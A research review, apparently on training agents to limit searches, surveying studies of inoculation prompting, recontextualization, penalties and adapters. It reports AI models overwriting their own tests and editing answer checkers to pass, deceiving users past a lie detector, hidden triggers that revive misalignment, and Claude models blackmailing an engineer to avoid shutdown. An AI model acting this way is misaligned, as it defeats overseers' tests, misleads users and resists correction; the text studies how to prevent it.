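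| Unwanted trait | Model | Generating prompt | Training prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers that exploit a stated metric | GPT-4.1-mini | Discourages it | Permits it | Less of it than before training, whereas ordinary training increased it |
| Code written to pass an incorrect test | GPT-4.1-mini | Discourages it | Permits it | Training no longer taught it |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3-8B-Base | Discourages it | Neutral | Less sycophancy at equal quality, but about 2% worse at following precise instructions |
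| Deception, with a detector that catches 70% of lies | Llama-3.1-8B | "be honest to the user" | Neutral, or asks for lies | Higher training reward and higher true reward |
| Deception, with a detector that catches 95% of lies | Llama-3.1-8B | As above | As above | Lower training reward and lower true reward |

The right-hand column shows the comparison with ordinary training on the same reward. Only the two deception experiments used GRPO. In the others, the researchers sampled many responses and fine-tuned on those with the best scores.

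#### When it lowered the reward

The two deception experiments differ only in the detector that supplied the training labels. A truthful response earned 1 point, an undetected lie 2, and a detected lie −1. With the weaker detector, a lie chosen at random earns an average of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 points, so a model gains from lying only if it learns which lies escape detection. With recontextualization, the model earned more reward and deceived less.

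With the stronger detector, ordinary training already reduced deception. Recontextualization therefore had no learned deception to prevent, and the mismatch between its two prompts only made training less effective. It still improved on the untrained model, but its gains in both honesty and reward were smaller than those from ordinary training. A developer with a good cost penalty could face a similar loss from changing prompts between generating responses and training on them.

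The gain with the weaker detector was also less informative than it looked. GRPO divides a response's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that wrote it, and leaves many responses out of the update when this ratio is too far from 1. With two different prompts, many ratios were far from 1 from the start. The researchers later found that unrelated training prompts, or ordinary training with similarly distorted ratios, did about as well. The benefit therefore came at least partly from learning less from each batch, and the researchers now recommend calculating the ratio differently. The fine-tuning experiments don't have this problem.

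A mismatch can also teach a model to ignore instructions. In the deception experiment, only 25% of responses were deceptive at the start of training, but the training prompt always asked for lies. The trained models became somewhat worse at following instructions in general. Context distillation should harm instruction-following less, because deleting an instruction doesn't leave the model contradicting one.

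#### The reverse order

Swapping the two prompts has the opposite effect. When the model generated responses under a prompt encouraging misbehavior and was then trained on them without that prompt, it learned to misbehave. In one case it learned to reward hack even though all the labels were correct. This is context distillation with a bad instruction. It suggests that an instruction can affect responses in ways a reward doesn't measure, such as how the model reasons before giving an honest answer.

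When training an agent to be thrifty, the prompt used to generate the training data therefore matters more than it might seem. Suppose a developer asks an agent to limit its searches, keeps only the attempts that found the right answer, and trains the agent on them with the request removed. The agent might learn to look for reasons to stop, as well as to search less. That habit could be useful or harmful, depending on how good the reasons are.

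### A deduction compared with a framing

The experiments so far have kept the reward fixed, but *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) also tests changes to it. The paper compares inoculation prompting with penalties for detected hacks, which makes it the closest existing comparison between changing the framing and deducting reward without explanation. It trains Qwen3-4B on coding problems in which the model can overwrite its own tests, and on a medical conversation in which part of the reward goes to sycophantic answers.

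*Steering RL Training*, a longer account of the coding experiments, reports that the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could replace this function with its own. Before training, the model tried to replace it in 0.09% of attempts. During RL, it discovered the loophole without any hint within about 80 to 100 steps.

The researchers trained three runs per condition. The penalty equalled the reward for a correct answer, and they did not mention the penalty in the prompt. For inoculation, they added a system prompt asking the model to aim only at passing the tests, or to look for loopholes. Some versions described the loophole outright. The researchers removed this system prompt for the test. They also renamed the evaluation function so that the model couldn't rely on having memorized its name.

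| Training | Hacking in the test |
|---|---|
| Environment without the loophole | About 0% |
| Loophole, no intervention | 79% |
| Penalty, every hack detected | About 0% |
| Detected hacks left out of the update, every hack detected | 0.9% |
| Penalty, detector 90% accurate | 15% on average, with hacking in one run of three |
| Penalty, detector reading the model's activations | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | From low to almost complete, depending on the run |

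The accurate penalty also gave better coding results than training without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Inoculation only partly protected the model. The most effective prompt, which combined the aim of passing the tests with a description of the loophole, reduced coding performance the most.

Leaving out the hacks didn't fully stop hacking. The model kept writing its own test functions alongside correct solutions, since nothing discouraged that, and full hacks gradually returned. Similarly, Zavidnyi and colleagues found that a cap still shortened answers when unfinished attempts were left out.

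The detectors helped even though they were often wrong. The one that read activations was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet the model didn't learn to hack in any run that used its penalty. A cheap language model used as a judge was right about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks and gave some protection. Its many false alarms hurt coding, because penalizing a whole response also discourages the legitimate code in it. Costs are easier to measure, since a program can count tokens and searches exactly. But a count doesn't show which searches were unnecessary, so a cost penalty can also discourage useful ones.

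#### The same comparison on a number puzzle

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared more interventions on a simpler task. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also edit the file that checks the answer. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, was first trained on 15,599 worked solutions, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. RL with no intervention then brought its hacking rate to 96%.

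Their penalty reduced the reward for a detected hack from 1 to $1-p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even at the largest setting a hack still earned 0.25, more than an honest failure, which earned nothing. It might seem that such a penalty would leave hacking profitable, but GRPO rewards an attempt only for beating its group's average. Suppose that eight attempts contain two correct solutions, three hacks and three failures:

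| Penalty $p$ | Reward for a hack | Group average | Effect on hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.53 | More likely |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.34 | Less likely |

As the model gets better at the puzzle, the average reward rises and even the small penalty starts to discourage hacking. With six correct solutions, one hack and one failure, the average at $p=0.25$ is 0.84, above the 0.75 that a hack earns. But on puzzles the model never solves, a hack still earns more than an honest failure under both penalties.

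All the interventions held hacking below 20% of attempts, but they differed widely in how often the model solved the puzzle honestly. Telling the model not to modify the tests reduced hacking fastest but then harmed its real performance. A strict version of the instruction drove honest success to zero, and a milder one left it near 40%. Under inoculation, honest success fell early in training and partly recovered later. With penalties, it recovered and kept improving.

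The penalties also reduced cheating on other tasks. As the penalty grew, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. No penalty applied in those tests, and the prompts had never mentioned one. Khalifa and colleagues also found that hacking nearly disappeared after inoculation once they removed the instruction, whereas inoculation gave erratic results in *Steering RL Training*.

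#### How far the comparison reaches

In both studies, models trained with an unexplained penalty stayed restrained even when the test prompt didn't mention it. Hidden token caps had the same effect. Inoculation was much less reliable in *Steering RL Training*. Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation, like the penalties, nearly eliminated hacking, but it preserved less of the model's honest performance.

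The studies don't isolate the effect of framing, because the penalized and inoculated models had different rewards as well as different prompts. A penalty reduces the reward for hacking, while inoculation leaves that reward in place and is meant to limit where hacking appears.

Another difference is that these models rarely hacked before RL, so a penalty only had to stop a habit from forming, whereas an agent that already searches too much needs a penalty that weakens an existing habit.

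### Which cause gets the credit

General permission to hack was enough in MacDiarmid and colleagues' RL experiments, but the fine-tuning experiments often needed specific wording. In earlier fine-tuning work, Jose found that simple permission failed when the hacks were realistic and subtle. The instruction that worked was close to the one used to generate the training responses.

Alex Mallen, a co-author of Wichers and colleagues' paper, suggests a reason:

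1. In on-policy RL, a well-behaved model that hacks after receiving permission probably does so because of the permission.
2. When the hack earns reward, training is therefore likely to strengthen the link between the permission and the hack.
3. Removing the permission then removes much of the reason to hack.
4. In SFT, the responses may come from somewhere else, so the instruction explains only the behaviour it describes. If a response hacks the tests and also insults the user, a request to hack leaves the insult unexplained.

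The argument also exposes a weakness in recontextualization. A model that hacks after being asked not to has some reason for hacking other than following instructions, and training can strengthen that reason even if the developer adds permission to the prompt afterwards. Mallen proposes a filter that would keep only responses the model was also fairly likely to write under the permissive prompt. He presents all this as a hypothesis that still needs to be tested with experiments.

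The existing results only partly support this explanation. It predicts that hacking should mostly disappear once the permission is removed, as Khalifa and colleagues observed. *Steering RL Training* found that it often didn't, even though training was on-policy. One possible reason is that permission starts the hacking but doesn't sustain it. After a hundred steps of reward, a model may hack because it has learned to, and further training may then tie the hacking less closely to the prompt.

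Kohonen concludes from such leftovers that tying a behaviour to an instruction helps only if the situations that bring it out are rare in use. Coding agents meet situations that resemble their training all the time. Chances for thrift are even more common, because almost any task can be done with fewer tokens. Kohonen would rather discourage the model from trying hacks during training. In the recontextualization experiments he cites, this often suppressed hacking completely, while inoculation left fairly high rates, though the samples were small.

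### A prediction for thrift

The experiments on hacking and sycophancy suggest what should happen to thrift under different combinations of prompts. The following table is an inference from those traits, with the same search penalty assumed throughout:

| Prompt while the agent searches | Prompt during the update | Expected behaviour in a silent setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Use few searches" | No instruction | Thrift carries over |
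| "Use few searches" | "Use few searches" | Thrift depends more on the instruction, and is weaker without it |
| No instruction | No instruction | Thrift carries over, as far as the penalty taught it |

The first row is context distillation, which made brevity last in Wichers and colleagues' experiment. It may also have an advantage over the third row, because the request leads the agent to make frugal attempts from the start of RL rather than having to find them by chance. If the request is too harsh, though, the agent will rarely try a third search and so may not learn when one is useful.

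The second row is less certain. Zavidnyi and colleagues' models kept giving short answers without the budget statement that had been in every training prompt, which counts against it. Mallen's argument could explain this result. The stated budget had barely shortened the untrained model's answers, so the short answers that earned reward were mostly short for other reasons, and training would have done little to tie brevity to the statement. If so, keeping the instruction should matter most when the untrained model already obeys it.

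## Traits that return with the training cue

The predictions for thrift so far depend on what the training instruction means. In a rival explanation, the meaning doesn't matter. If every training prompt contains the same sentence, a model may show what it learned mainly when that sentence is present. This effect, called conditionalization, could result from a sentence about the weather as easily as from one about budgets. A developer who wants lasting thrift would then have to check every sentence repeated across the training prompts, not just requests for thrift.

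### A fact about Venus

Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke tested the rival explanation in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They repeated seven published inoculation experiments and added irrelevant prompts as a control. In one, they trained a model on harmful medical advice under the system prompt "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." In another, the prompt described the model as a perfume designer. They first checked that such prompts didn't bring out the traits in the untrained model.

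The clearest results came from pairs of styles, such as French and playfulness. The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 responses in playful French, aiming to keep the French and lose the playfulness. Irrelevant prompts partly or fully suppressed some of the traits, and the effect was stronger with larger training sets. The real inoculation prompt, which asked for a playful response, also suppressed the French.

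In the experiment on insecure code, a model trained under Qwen's default system prompt and tested under "You are a helpful assistant" showed much less emergent misalignment than one trained and tested under the same prompt, even though both prompts were ordinary and neither was meant to inoculate the model.

Riché and Warncke rated the strength of each effect in words:

| Experiment | Irrelevant prompts suppressed a trait | Fixed inoculation prompt weakened the wanted trait too |
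|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish in capitals | No | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong |
| Answers that exploit a stated grading rule | Moderate | Strong |
| Toxic replies to Reddit posts | Moderate | Moderate |
| Code that passes only the visible test | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

Each data point comes from a single training run, so the differences between "moderate" and "strong" are weak evidence. In the three experiments on medical advice, insecure code and grading rules, the "wanted" trait was the narrow bad behaviour, and the unwanted trait was the broader misalignment that follows from it. When the researchers added a separate wanted habit of citing sources to the medical data, the inoculation prompt strengthened that habit. They suspect that misalignment had been weakening it.

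#### Thousands of rewordings

If the exact wording of the prompt has become a cue for the traits, varying the wording while keeping the meaning should weaken that connection. Riché and Warncke therefore replaced the single inoculation prompt with several thousand rewordings. In the experiments with pairs of styles, this restored most of the wanted trait and only a little of the unwanted one.

In most of the other experiments, both traits came back. With insecure code, rewording the prompt removed all of its protection against emergent misalignment. The protection may have come from the repeated wording. Or a model may learn to connect a trait with a request more slowly when the request keeps changing, in which case rewording weakens real inoculation too. Riché and Warncke say their experiments can't tell these explanations apart.

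*Shifting the Gradient* found the same weakening with far fewer rewordings. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on sycophantic answers and scored sycophancy from 0 to 100:

| Inoculation prompts used in training | Sycophancy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 94.1 |
| One (average of nine runs, each with a different prompt) | 5.6 |
| Three, chosen at random for each example | 41.1 |
| Four | 52.6 |
| Five | 79.5 |

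The prompts in the larger sets weren't obviously worse. At the start of training, their average effect on the gradient was within the range for single prompts. The researchers suspect that protection depends on repeating the same prompt from step to step.

#### Where the irrelevant prompts did nothing

The Spanish experiment goes against the rival explanation because its irrelevant prompts made the Spanish and the capitals spread more readily to chat questions. This result surprised Riché and Warncke.

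*Shifting the Gradient* has stronger evidence against it. In its main experiment, the researchers trained the same Qwen model on malicious answers. When the training prompts included random sentences, the model learned 97% as much malice as it did without any defence. With neutral instructions, it learned 95% as much. Prompts that asked for malice nearly eliminated the malice when the researchers used a single prompt throughout.

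A detail of the test setup may reconcile the two papers. *Shifting the Gradient* put its prompts in the user's message and normally kept the system prompt the same in training and testing. Changing the system prompt for the test removed most of the malice that remained after real inoculation, and also reduced malice in several models trained with off-topic prompts. Apparently, an unchanged system prompt can sustain a trait even when another sentence from training is missing. How much a trait fades would then depend on how much of the training prompt remains in the test.

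#### When the prompt leaves nothing to learn

Some inoculation prompts in these experiments may have worked only because they already asked for everything in the training data. For insecure code, a prompt describing general misalignment didn't work, but one explicitly asking for insecure code did. Riché and Warncke raise the same doubt about their prompts for harmful medical advice and for exploiting grading rules.

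They still think the prompt's meaning accounts for most of the effect when inoculation works. The share that comes from the change of prompt varies between experiments, and they couldn't measure it.

#### Giving a meaningless tag a meaning

Another way to isolate the effect of a prompt's meaning is to keep the prompt the same and change what the model has learned about it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a tag and trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents in which AI systems behave unsafely only when the tag is present. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the tag in the system prompt and tested it without the tag.

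The model gave risky advice in 21% of answers and was misaligned in 17% of answers on broader tests. The rates were 49% and 41% for a control model that had the same system prompts but had never read the documents, so the wording of the prompts had no effect until the model had learned what it meant.

Documents also helped when they tied the tag to something harmless and irrelevant, such as steering every conversation to baking. Compared with no intervention, they reduced risky advice by about 9 percentage points and broader misalignment by 13, while documents about unsafe behaviour reduced them by 32 and 20. So a good part of the broader effect needed only the idea that the tag marks a special mode. The results also depended on the model, since the same recipe didn't work at 30 billion parameters and had mixed results at 550 billion.

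### What standard tests miss

If a trait has been conditionalized on a training cue, it should return when the cue does. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in models that had passed the usual tests for emergent misalignment.

Two experiments showed that the cue doesn't have to be a fixed sentence. In the first, GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 recipes, a fifth of which contained poisonous ingredients, always in fish dishes. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but up to 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the questions had a maritime theme, even though the questions had nothing to do with cooking. In the second, a fifth of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat. Misalignment stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers laid out like code.

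A cost penalty could make a model's behaviour depend on the prompt in the same way. If developers penalise token use only in coding tasks, the model may learn to be brief whenever a prompt looks like code.

#### Prompts with the opposite meaning

Inoculated models had wider and stranger triggers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that called it malicious. It behaved well without a system prompt, but several harmless ones, including requests for honesty, brought misaligned answers back. These harmless prompts had no such effect on the untrained model or on one trained with secure code. (The untrained model is an important control here, because a prompt that asks for malice can produce it in a model that has learned nothing new.)

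Another experiment trained models on a small set of answers matching Hitler's biography, always paired with an unusual formatting instruction. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the test used that formatting. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with a role-play instruction as inoculation. Seven of them gave that name in at most 1% of answers when the test left out the role-play instruction, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the test included it, far higher than without inoculation.

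Instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back at substantial rates, as did unrelated instructions that shared a few words with the original. The rates varied widely between training runs. One prompt had no effect on some models and produced the persona in 90% of answers from others. When models were trained with a second, more specific inoculation instruction, only close paraphrases of it brought the persona back.

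A sentence and its negation share most of their words, which may be part of the reason. But shared wording isn't a very good predictor of which prompts revive the trait. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* compared the model's internal activations under different prompts, just before it began to answer. Prompts that produced activations similar to those from the inoculated training examples were the most likely to revive the trait.

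| Trait | Model | Rank correlation with similar activations | Rank correlation with similar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The researchers chose the layer of each model where the correlation was highest, which makes the activation figures look stronger. They also didn't alter the activations to see whether the trait would change too, so the similarity may accompany the return of a trait without causing it.

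#### Training on the model's own answers

Most of these experiments trained a model on text it hadn't written, while RL with a cost penalty trains it on its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues used SFT to approximate training on a model's own attempts. They used a system prompt to get models to answer trivia questions wrongly, then trained each model on either its own answers or another model's. They then asked the standard questions with the training prompt in place.

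| Model | Misaligned after training on another model's answers (%) | Misaligned after training on its own answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1 | 15.1 |

After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 also showed no misalignment under a harmless variant of the prompt or one with the opposite meaning. Qwen3-32B hardly benefited from such training in this comparison, but it did in another, where its misalignment rate was 2.3% with the training and 11.5% without it.

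The way answers were selected may explain the difference for Qwen. To keep the models from relearning their own habits, the researchers discarded answers by arbitrary rules, such as any containing a word that begins with "a". In one pair of experiments, that rule accepted only 22% of Qwen's answers, and Qwen's own text did no better than GPT-4.1's. The rule behind the 2.3% result accepted 45%. A strict filter leaves answers that are unusual even for the model that wrote them. A steep cost penalty has much the same effect when it rewards a few exceptionally short attempts, so on-policy training may offer less protection in that case.

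Including reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. Under the training prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 3.1% misaligned answers after training on Qwen's wrong answers with the reasoning behind them, and 6.3% after training on the same data with the reasoning removed. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning makes explicit the innocent explanation that the user asked for a wrong answer. They also compare both figures with the 18.4% in the table, but that comparison, unlike the one between 6.3% and 3.1%, doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning, because the 18.4% model learned from a different set of answers that had at most eight words each, whereas these had at least 20.

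These two factors could help explain why permission to hack worked so well in Anthropic's RL runs, which were on-policy and included reasoning. But on-policy RL doesn't always make these methods work. O'Brien and colleagues also used GRPO to reward dangerous advice in models that answered without reasoning, and inoculation prompting and most versions of the learned tag failed in at least one run each. When the training questions also came with detailed formatting rules, adding such rules to the test questions raised misalignment in the models with the tag, because the formatting had become a cue too.

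### Two attempts at a repair

#### Removing the cue from the model

*Inoculation Adapters* replaces the prompt with a removable piece of the model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can train while leaving the rest of the model alone. The method has three steps:

1. Train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait only.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on data that shows both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
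3. Throw the first adapter away and keep the second.

The model already shows the unwanted trait during the second step, so training puts little pressure on the second adapter to learn it. Users can't bring back the first adapter with a sentence, because it has been removed.

An adapter supplies the trait without indicating that the environment is flawed or that the developers approve. Across nine SFT experiments, this suppressed the trait more strongly on average than inoculation prompting did, so an accurate description of the situation isn't necessary for suppression, at least in SFT. The result fits the October papers' account, in which training has less to correct, better than the idea that permission works by changing what an act means. A description could still matter in RL, where the model acts on what it reads.

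The controls also limit how much conditionalization can explain. Training with a frozen, random-weight adapter and then removing it, as was done with the real one, gave about the same result as using no adapter. But an adapter trained on an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and unwanted traits, which looks like conditionalization.

Adapters also work where a prompt can't bring out the trait. In one experiment, the training data was French text in a cipher that the model couldn't write on request. With an adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, while an inoculation prompt didn't stop it from learning the cipher. Adapters might also work for the skill of solving problems in few tokens, which a stated budget can't bring out.

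The plain version of the method retained less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting. Two variants, which let the model adjust how strongly the adapter applies, retained more but suppressed the unwanted trait less. In three experiments chosen because inoculation prompting had left accidental triggers, the researchers found no triggers that the plain version had added. The variants left some triggers, but these were weaker than those left by inoculation prompting. An automated search also found no new triggers for the plain version, though the researchers consider this weak evidence. The averages have wide margins of error, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

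#### Showing the model what to do without the cue

Ordinary inoculation gives a model no examples of how to behave without the inoculation prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) use stratified inoculation, which includes a small share of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The clean examples appear under many different ordinary prompts, while the rest keep the inoculation prompt. In the main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean, and the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of training.

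In all six experiments, which included French in capitals and dangerous medical advice, the unwanted trait appeared less under prompts that didn't ask for it. On average the models also kept more of the wanted trait, and they were less misaligned in each of the three experiments on harmful advice. Part of the gain came from repeating the clean examples. But when Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the same examples just as often under the inoculation prompt, the results were worse on both counts, so changing the prompt also mattered.

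The clean examples have to be free of the unwanted trait and show the wanted one. Mixing faulty examples in with the ordinary prompts made the unwanted trait much more common under those prompts, but putting good examples under the inoculation prompt did little harm. In the French experiment, clean examples with neither trait left the model speaking hardly more French than before training.

The trained models still showed the unwanted trait when a prompt asked for it. Adding clean examples with the inoculation prompt weakened this effect roughly in proportion to their share, but did not eliminate it. The researchers built their datasets so that they knew which examples were clean, but a developer would have to identify them with an imperfect classifier.

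A cost penalty avoids that last difficulty because developers control which episodes mention a budget. Results from stratified inoculation suggest that the episodes that don't mention a budget should use varied prompts, since a single standard prompt protected less well on average.

### Testing whether a budget is only a cue

Suppose an agent makes two searches per question when its prompt includes "You have 5 searches" and nearly four when that sentence is missing. The agent may have learned only to search less when it sees a sentence familiar from training, so the difference doesn't establish that it understands the limit or recognizes when there isn't one.

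To tell these apart, a developer could train another agent with the same penalty and an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as "Venus has no moons." The numbers below are invented, for an agent that made four searches before training:

| Sentence in every training prompt | Searches with that sentence in the test | Searches without it, if its meaning matters | Searches without it, if any fixed sentence becomes a cue |
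|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "You have 5 searches." | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| "Venus has no moons." | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The budget sentence gives the same result under both explanations, so the experiment needs the Venus sentence to distinguish them. It also needs a test with the training sentence restored, because an agent that searches freely without that sentence may never have learned to limit its searches. The untrained agent should also be tested with each sentence. If "You have 5 searches" already makes it stop at two searches, training didn't add the trained agent's restraint under that sentence.

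This control works best with a fixed budget. When the limit varies and the reward depends on it, the agent can learn the limit from the budget sentence but not from a fact about Venus. If the irrelevant sentence contained a number that rose and fell with the limit, the agent could learn to infer the limit from that number.

Varying the wording of the budget sentence during training is a weaker check. If the model then stays thrifty when the prompt mentions no budget, the fixed wording may have been a cue. But the results on sycophancy show that varied wording can also weaken real inoculation.

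The closest evidence on costs suggests that a budget statement doesn't always become a strong cue. Zavidnyi and colleagues' models stayed brief without the statement used in training. Because their brevity faded little, an irrelevant sentence would have added little. The models may have stayed brief because the mathematics problems resembled those in training, just as the unchanged system prompt sustained malice. A harder test would remove the budget statement and change the subject at the same time.

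Developers should also test prompts that say there is no budget. A user who writes "You have unlimited searches" wants thorough work, but the sentence closely resembles the one the agent saw when it learned to stop early. If thrift behaves like the persona in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the agent could search less after reading this sentence than when the prompt doesn't mention searches. GPT-4.1's results after training on its own answers suggest that the risk is smaller in on-policy RL, but the test needs only one extra prompt.

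## Giving the model a reason

Most of the instructions in these experiments were in the prompt, where a user can leave them out. Developers can also put a reason into the responses a model learns to imitate, or into documents it trains on. The model may then supply the reason itself when the prompt doesn't. Two papers from 2026 tested whether this helps a behaviour carry over to new situations. They covered conduct in ethical dilemmas, answer formatting, concern for animals and self-preservation, but not economical behaviour.

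### Good conduct with more explanation

In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would correct this without just teaching the model to pass the test. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in three kinds of dilemma, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before further training, it did so 22% of the time on average.

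They first trained the model on dilemmas much like those in the test. Claude generated the scenarios, and a judge model discarded every response that took the unethical option. SFT on the remaining 10,000 or so responses lowered the rate only to 15%.

The researchers then used context distillation, adding an instruction to the system prompt while generating the responses and deleting it before training. The most effective instruction described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, admits uncertainty, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. The judge again removed responses that showed bad conduct. The remaining responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

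In the third dataset, a user faces the dilemma instead of the AI and asks for advice. In one example, the security architect of a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why the grid's own staff should choose it, and suggests ways to speed up approvals instead. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked about as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas.

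| Training data | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, filtered for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, written under the best instruction | 29 million | About 3% |
| The same method with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, without revising the users' requests | – | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite of the answers | – | 19% |

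The model trained on advice also did better than the others on a broader audit of its behaviour. The audit result matters more than the equal test scores, because training on the test-like data could have taught a model to recognize the test.

#### What else changed

The plain responses also gave reasons. In one, an AI that inspects fishing vessels refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. The drop from 15% to 3% therefore comes from comparing less ethical reasoning with more, and the added instruction also determined the kind of reasoning.

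The instruction may also have changed how the AI behaves in the responses. In one sample written with the instruction, the AI lists its obligations, then decides to document an unfair evaluation openly and object through proper channels. The judge checked only that responses avoided the unethical option, so responses that passed could still differ in what the AI did instead. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the result, since the researchers found much the same pattern when they cut the datasets to 8,000 responses each.

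The advice dataset has a similar problem. To make it, Claude:

1. divided Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should think and behave, into sections;
2. invented a scenario for a user with a difficult problem;
3. drafted the user's request;
4. revised the request;
5. answered it under an instruction to follow the constitution;
6. rewrote the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view.

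Without the sixth step, the rate was 19%, barely below the starting rate. But the drafts from the fifth step were already meant to follow the constitution, and they presumably gave reasons for their advice. The rewrite could have improved those reasons, the advice itself, the tone or the thoroughness. To isolate the effect of the reasons, the researchers would have needed to test a version with the same advice but no explanation.

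The ablation also shows that an instruction during generation isn't always enough. The instruction reduced the rate to 3% when the dilemmas resembled the test, but similar drafts about users' problems had almost no effect until Claude rewrote them. Perhaps the reasoning has to be better when the training examples are less like the test.

Another of the instructions describes an AI that stops at nothing to achieve its goals. The researchers report that leaving it in the prompt during training, before well-behaved responses, reduces misconduct further. This is the negative inoculation that Wichers and colleagues observed. A developer could combine the two methods by training an agent on well-explained, frugal responses under a prompt that tells it to spend freely.

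### Reasons in documents and stories

Documents can hold longer explanations than responses to users can. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. The stories describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on a large, carefully built set of these texts, even though they weren't about blackmail.

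The researchers also compared the documents with chats that contained the same information. For each document, Claude wrote a user question that the document's content answered. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented fewer details about it than models trained on the chats. This suggests that a developer who wants a model to know why being economical is good should put the explanation in ordinary-looking text, and use example responses to show how to act on it.

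A model can know an explanation without accepting it, but in these experiments, the models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. The models still gave somewhat different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so some of what they learned may have remained knowledge about a character.

The improvement survived a later round of RL on a smaller Claude model, in environments designed to discourage harmful behaviour, so the reward supported what the documents taught. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it. Jose and Stastny's experiment is a reason for caution, because documents that presented hacking as useful didn't make learning to hack harmless. Likewise, a document about the value of careful research might not protect an agent from a search penalty that lets careless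 research earn a higher reward.

### A policy written into every answer

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) used a much simpler behaviour in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* so that they could vary one sentence at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 150 elementary maths problems whose solutions put the final answer in a box, a common format for maths answers. Then they asked the model for gift ideas, food recommendations, technical help and other things unrelated to maths, and counted how often it boxed its answer.

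The training solutions were the same in every condition except for an added opening sentence:

| Opening sentence of every training response | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same statement, without training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
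| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other neutral sentences | 21.5–24.7% |

The model mostly learned to box maths answers when it trained on examples alone. When the policy was also stated, it boxed almost everything, even when the boxed part of the response didn't count towards training.

A likely mechanism is that the model learns to write the policy at the start of its answers and then writes the rest to fit. When the researchers put the policy sentence at the start of a response during testing, boxing became more likely, as expected if this is right. But the policy doesn't have to come first. When they varied the position of a paraphrase within the first five sentences of the training responses for another model, Qwen3.5-4B, 95.6% of its non-maths answers had boxes.

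When a test prompt leaves out "Use few searches", the agent no longer reads that instruction. But an agent that has learned to begin its work by writing "I search only when I need to" can keep doing so whatever the prompt contains.

#### Why the neutral sentence matters

Stating a policy that covers gift ideas raised the rate at which the model boxed them by 84 points. A neutral control sentence about a larger set of problems, which doesn't mention boxes, raised it by 52, so learning the policy doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. Without this control, all 84 points would have looked like the effect of stating the policy.

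The researchers have no explanation for this result, but they suggest that the sentence may lead the model to treat any request as a problem that needs a formatted answer, in which case it isn't neutral. Alternatively, the sentence may have become a cue, as fixed sentences in prompts sometimes do. In training, a boxed answer always followed the same opening. If the model also wrote that opening before its gift ideas, it would have supplied its own cue. In that case, an irrelevant sentence in the response would help a behaviour spread, whereas Riché and Warncke found that irrelevant sentences in the prompt could suppress one.

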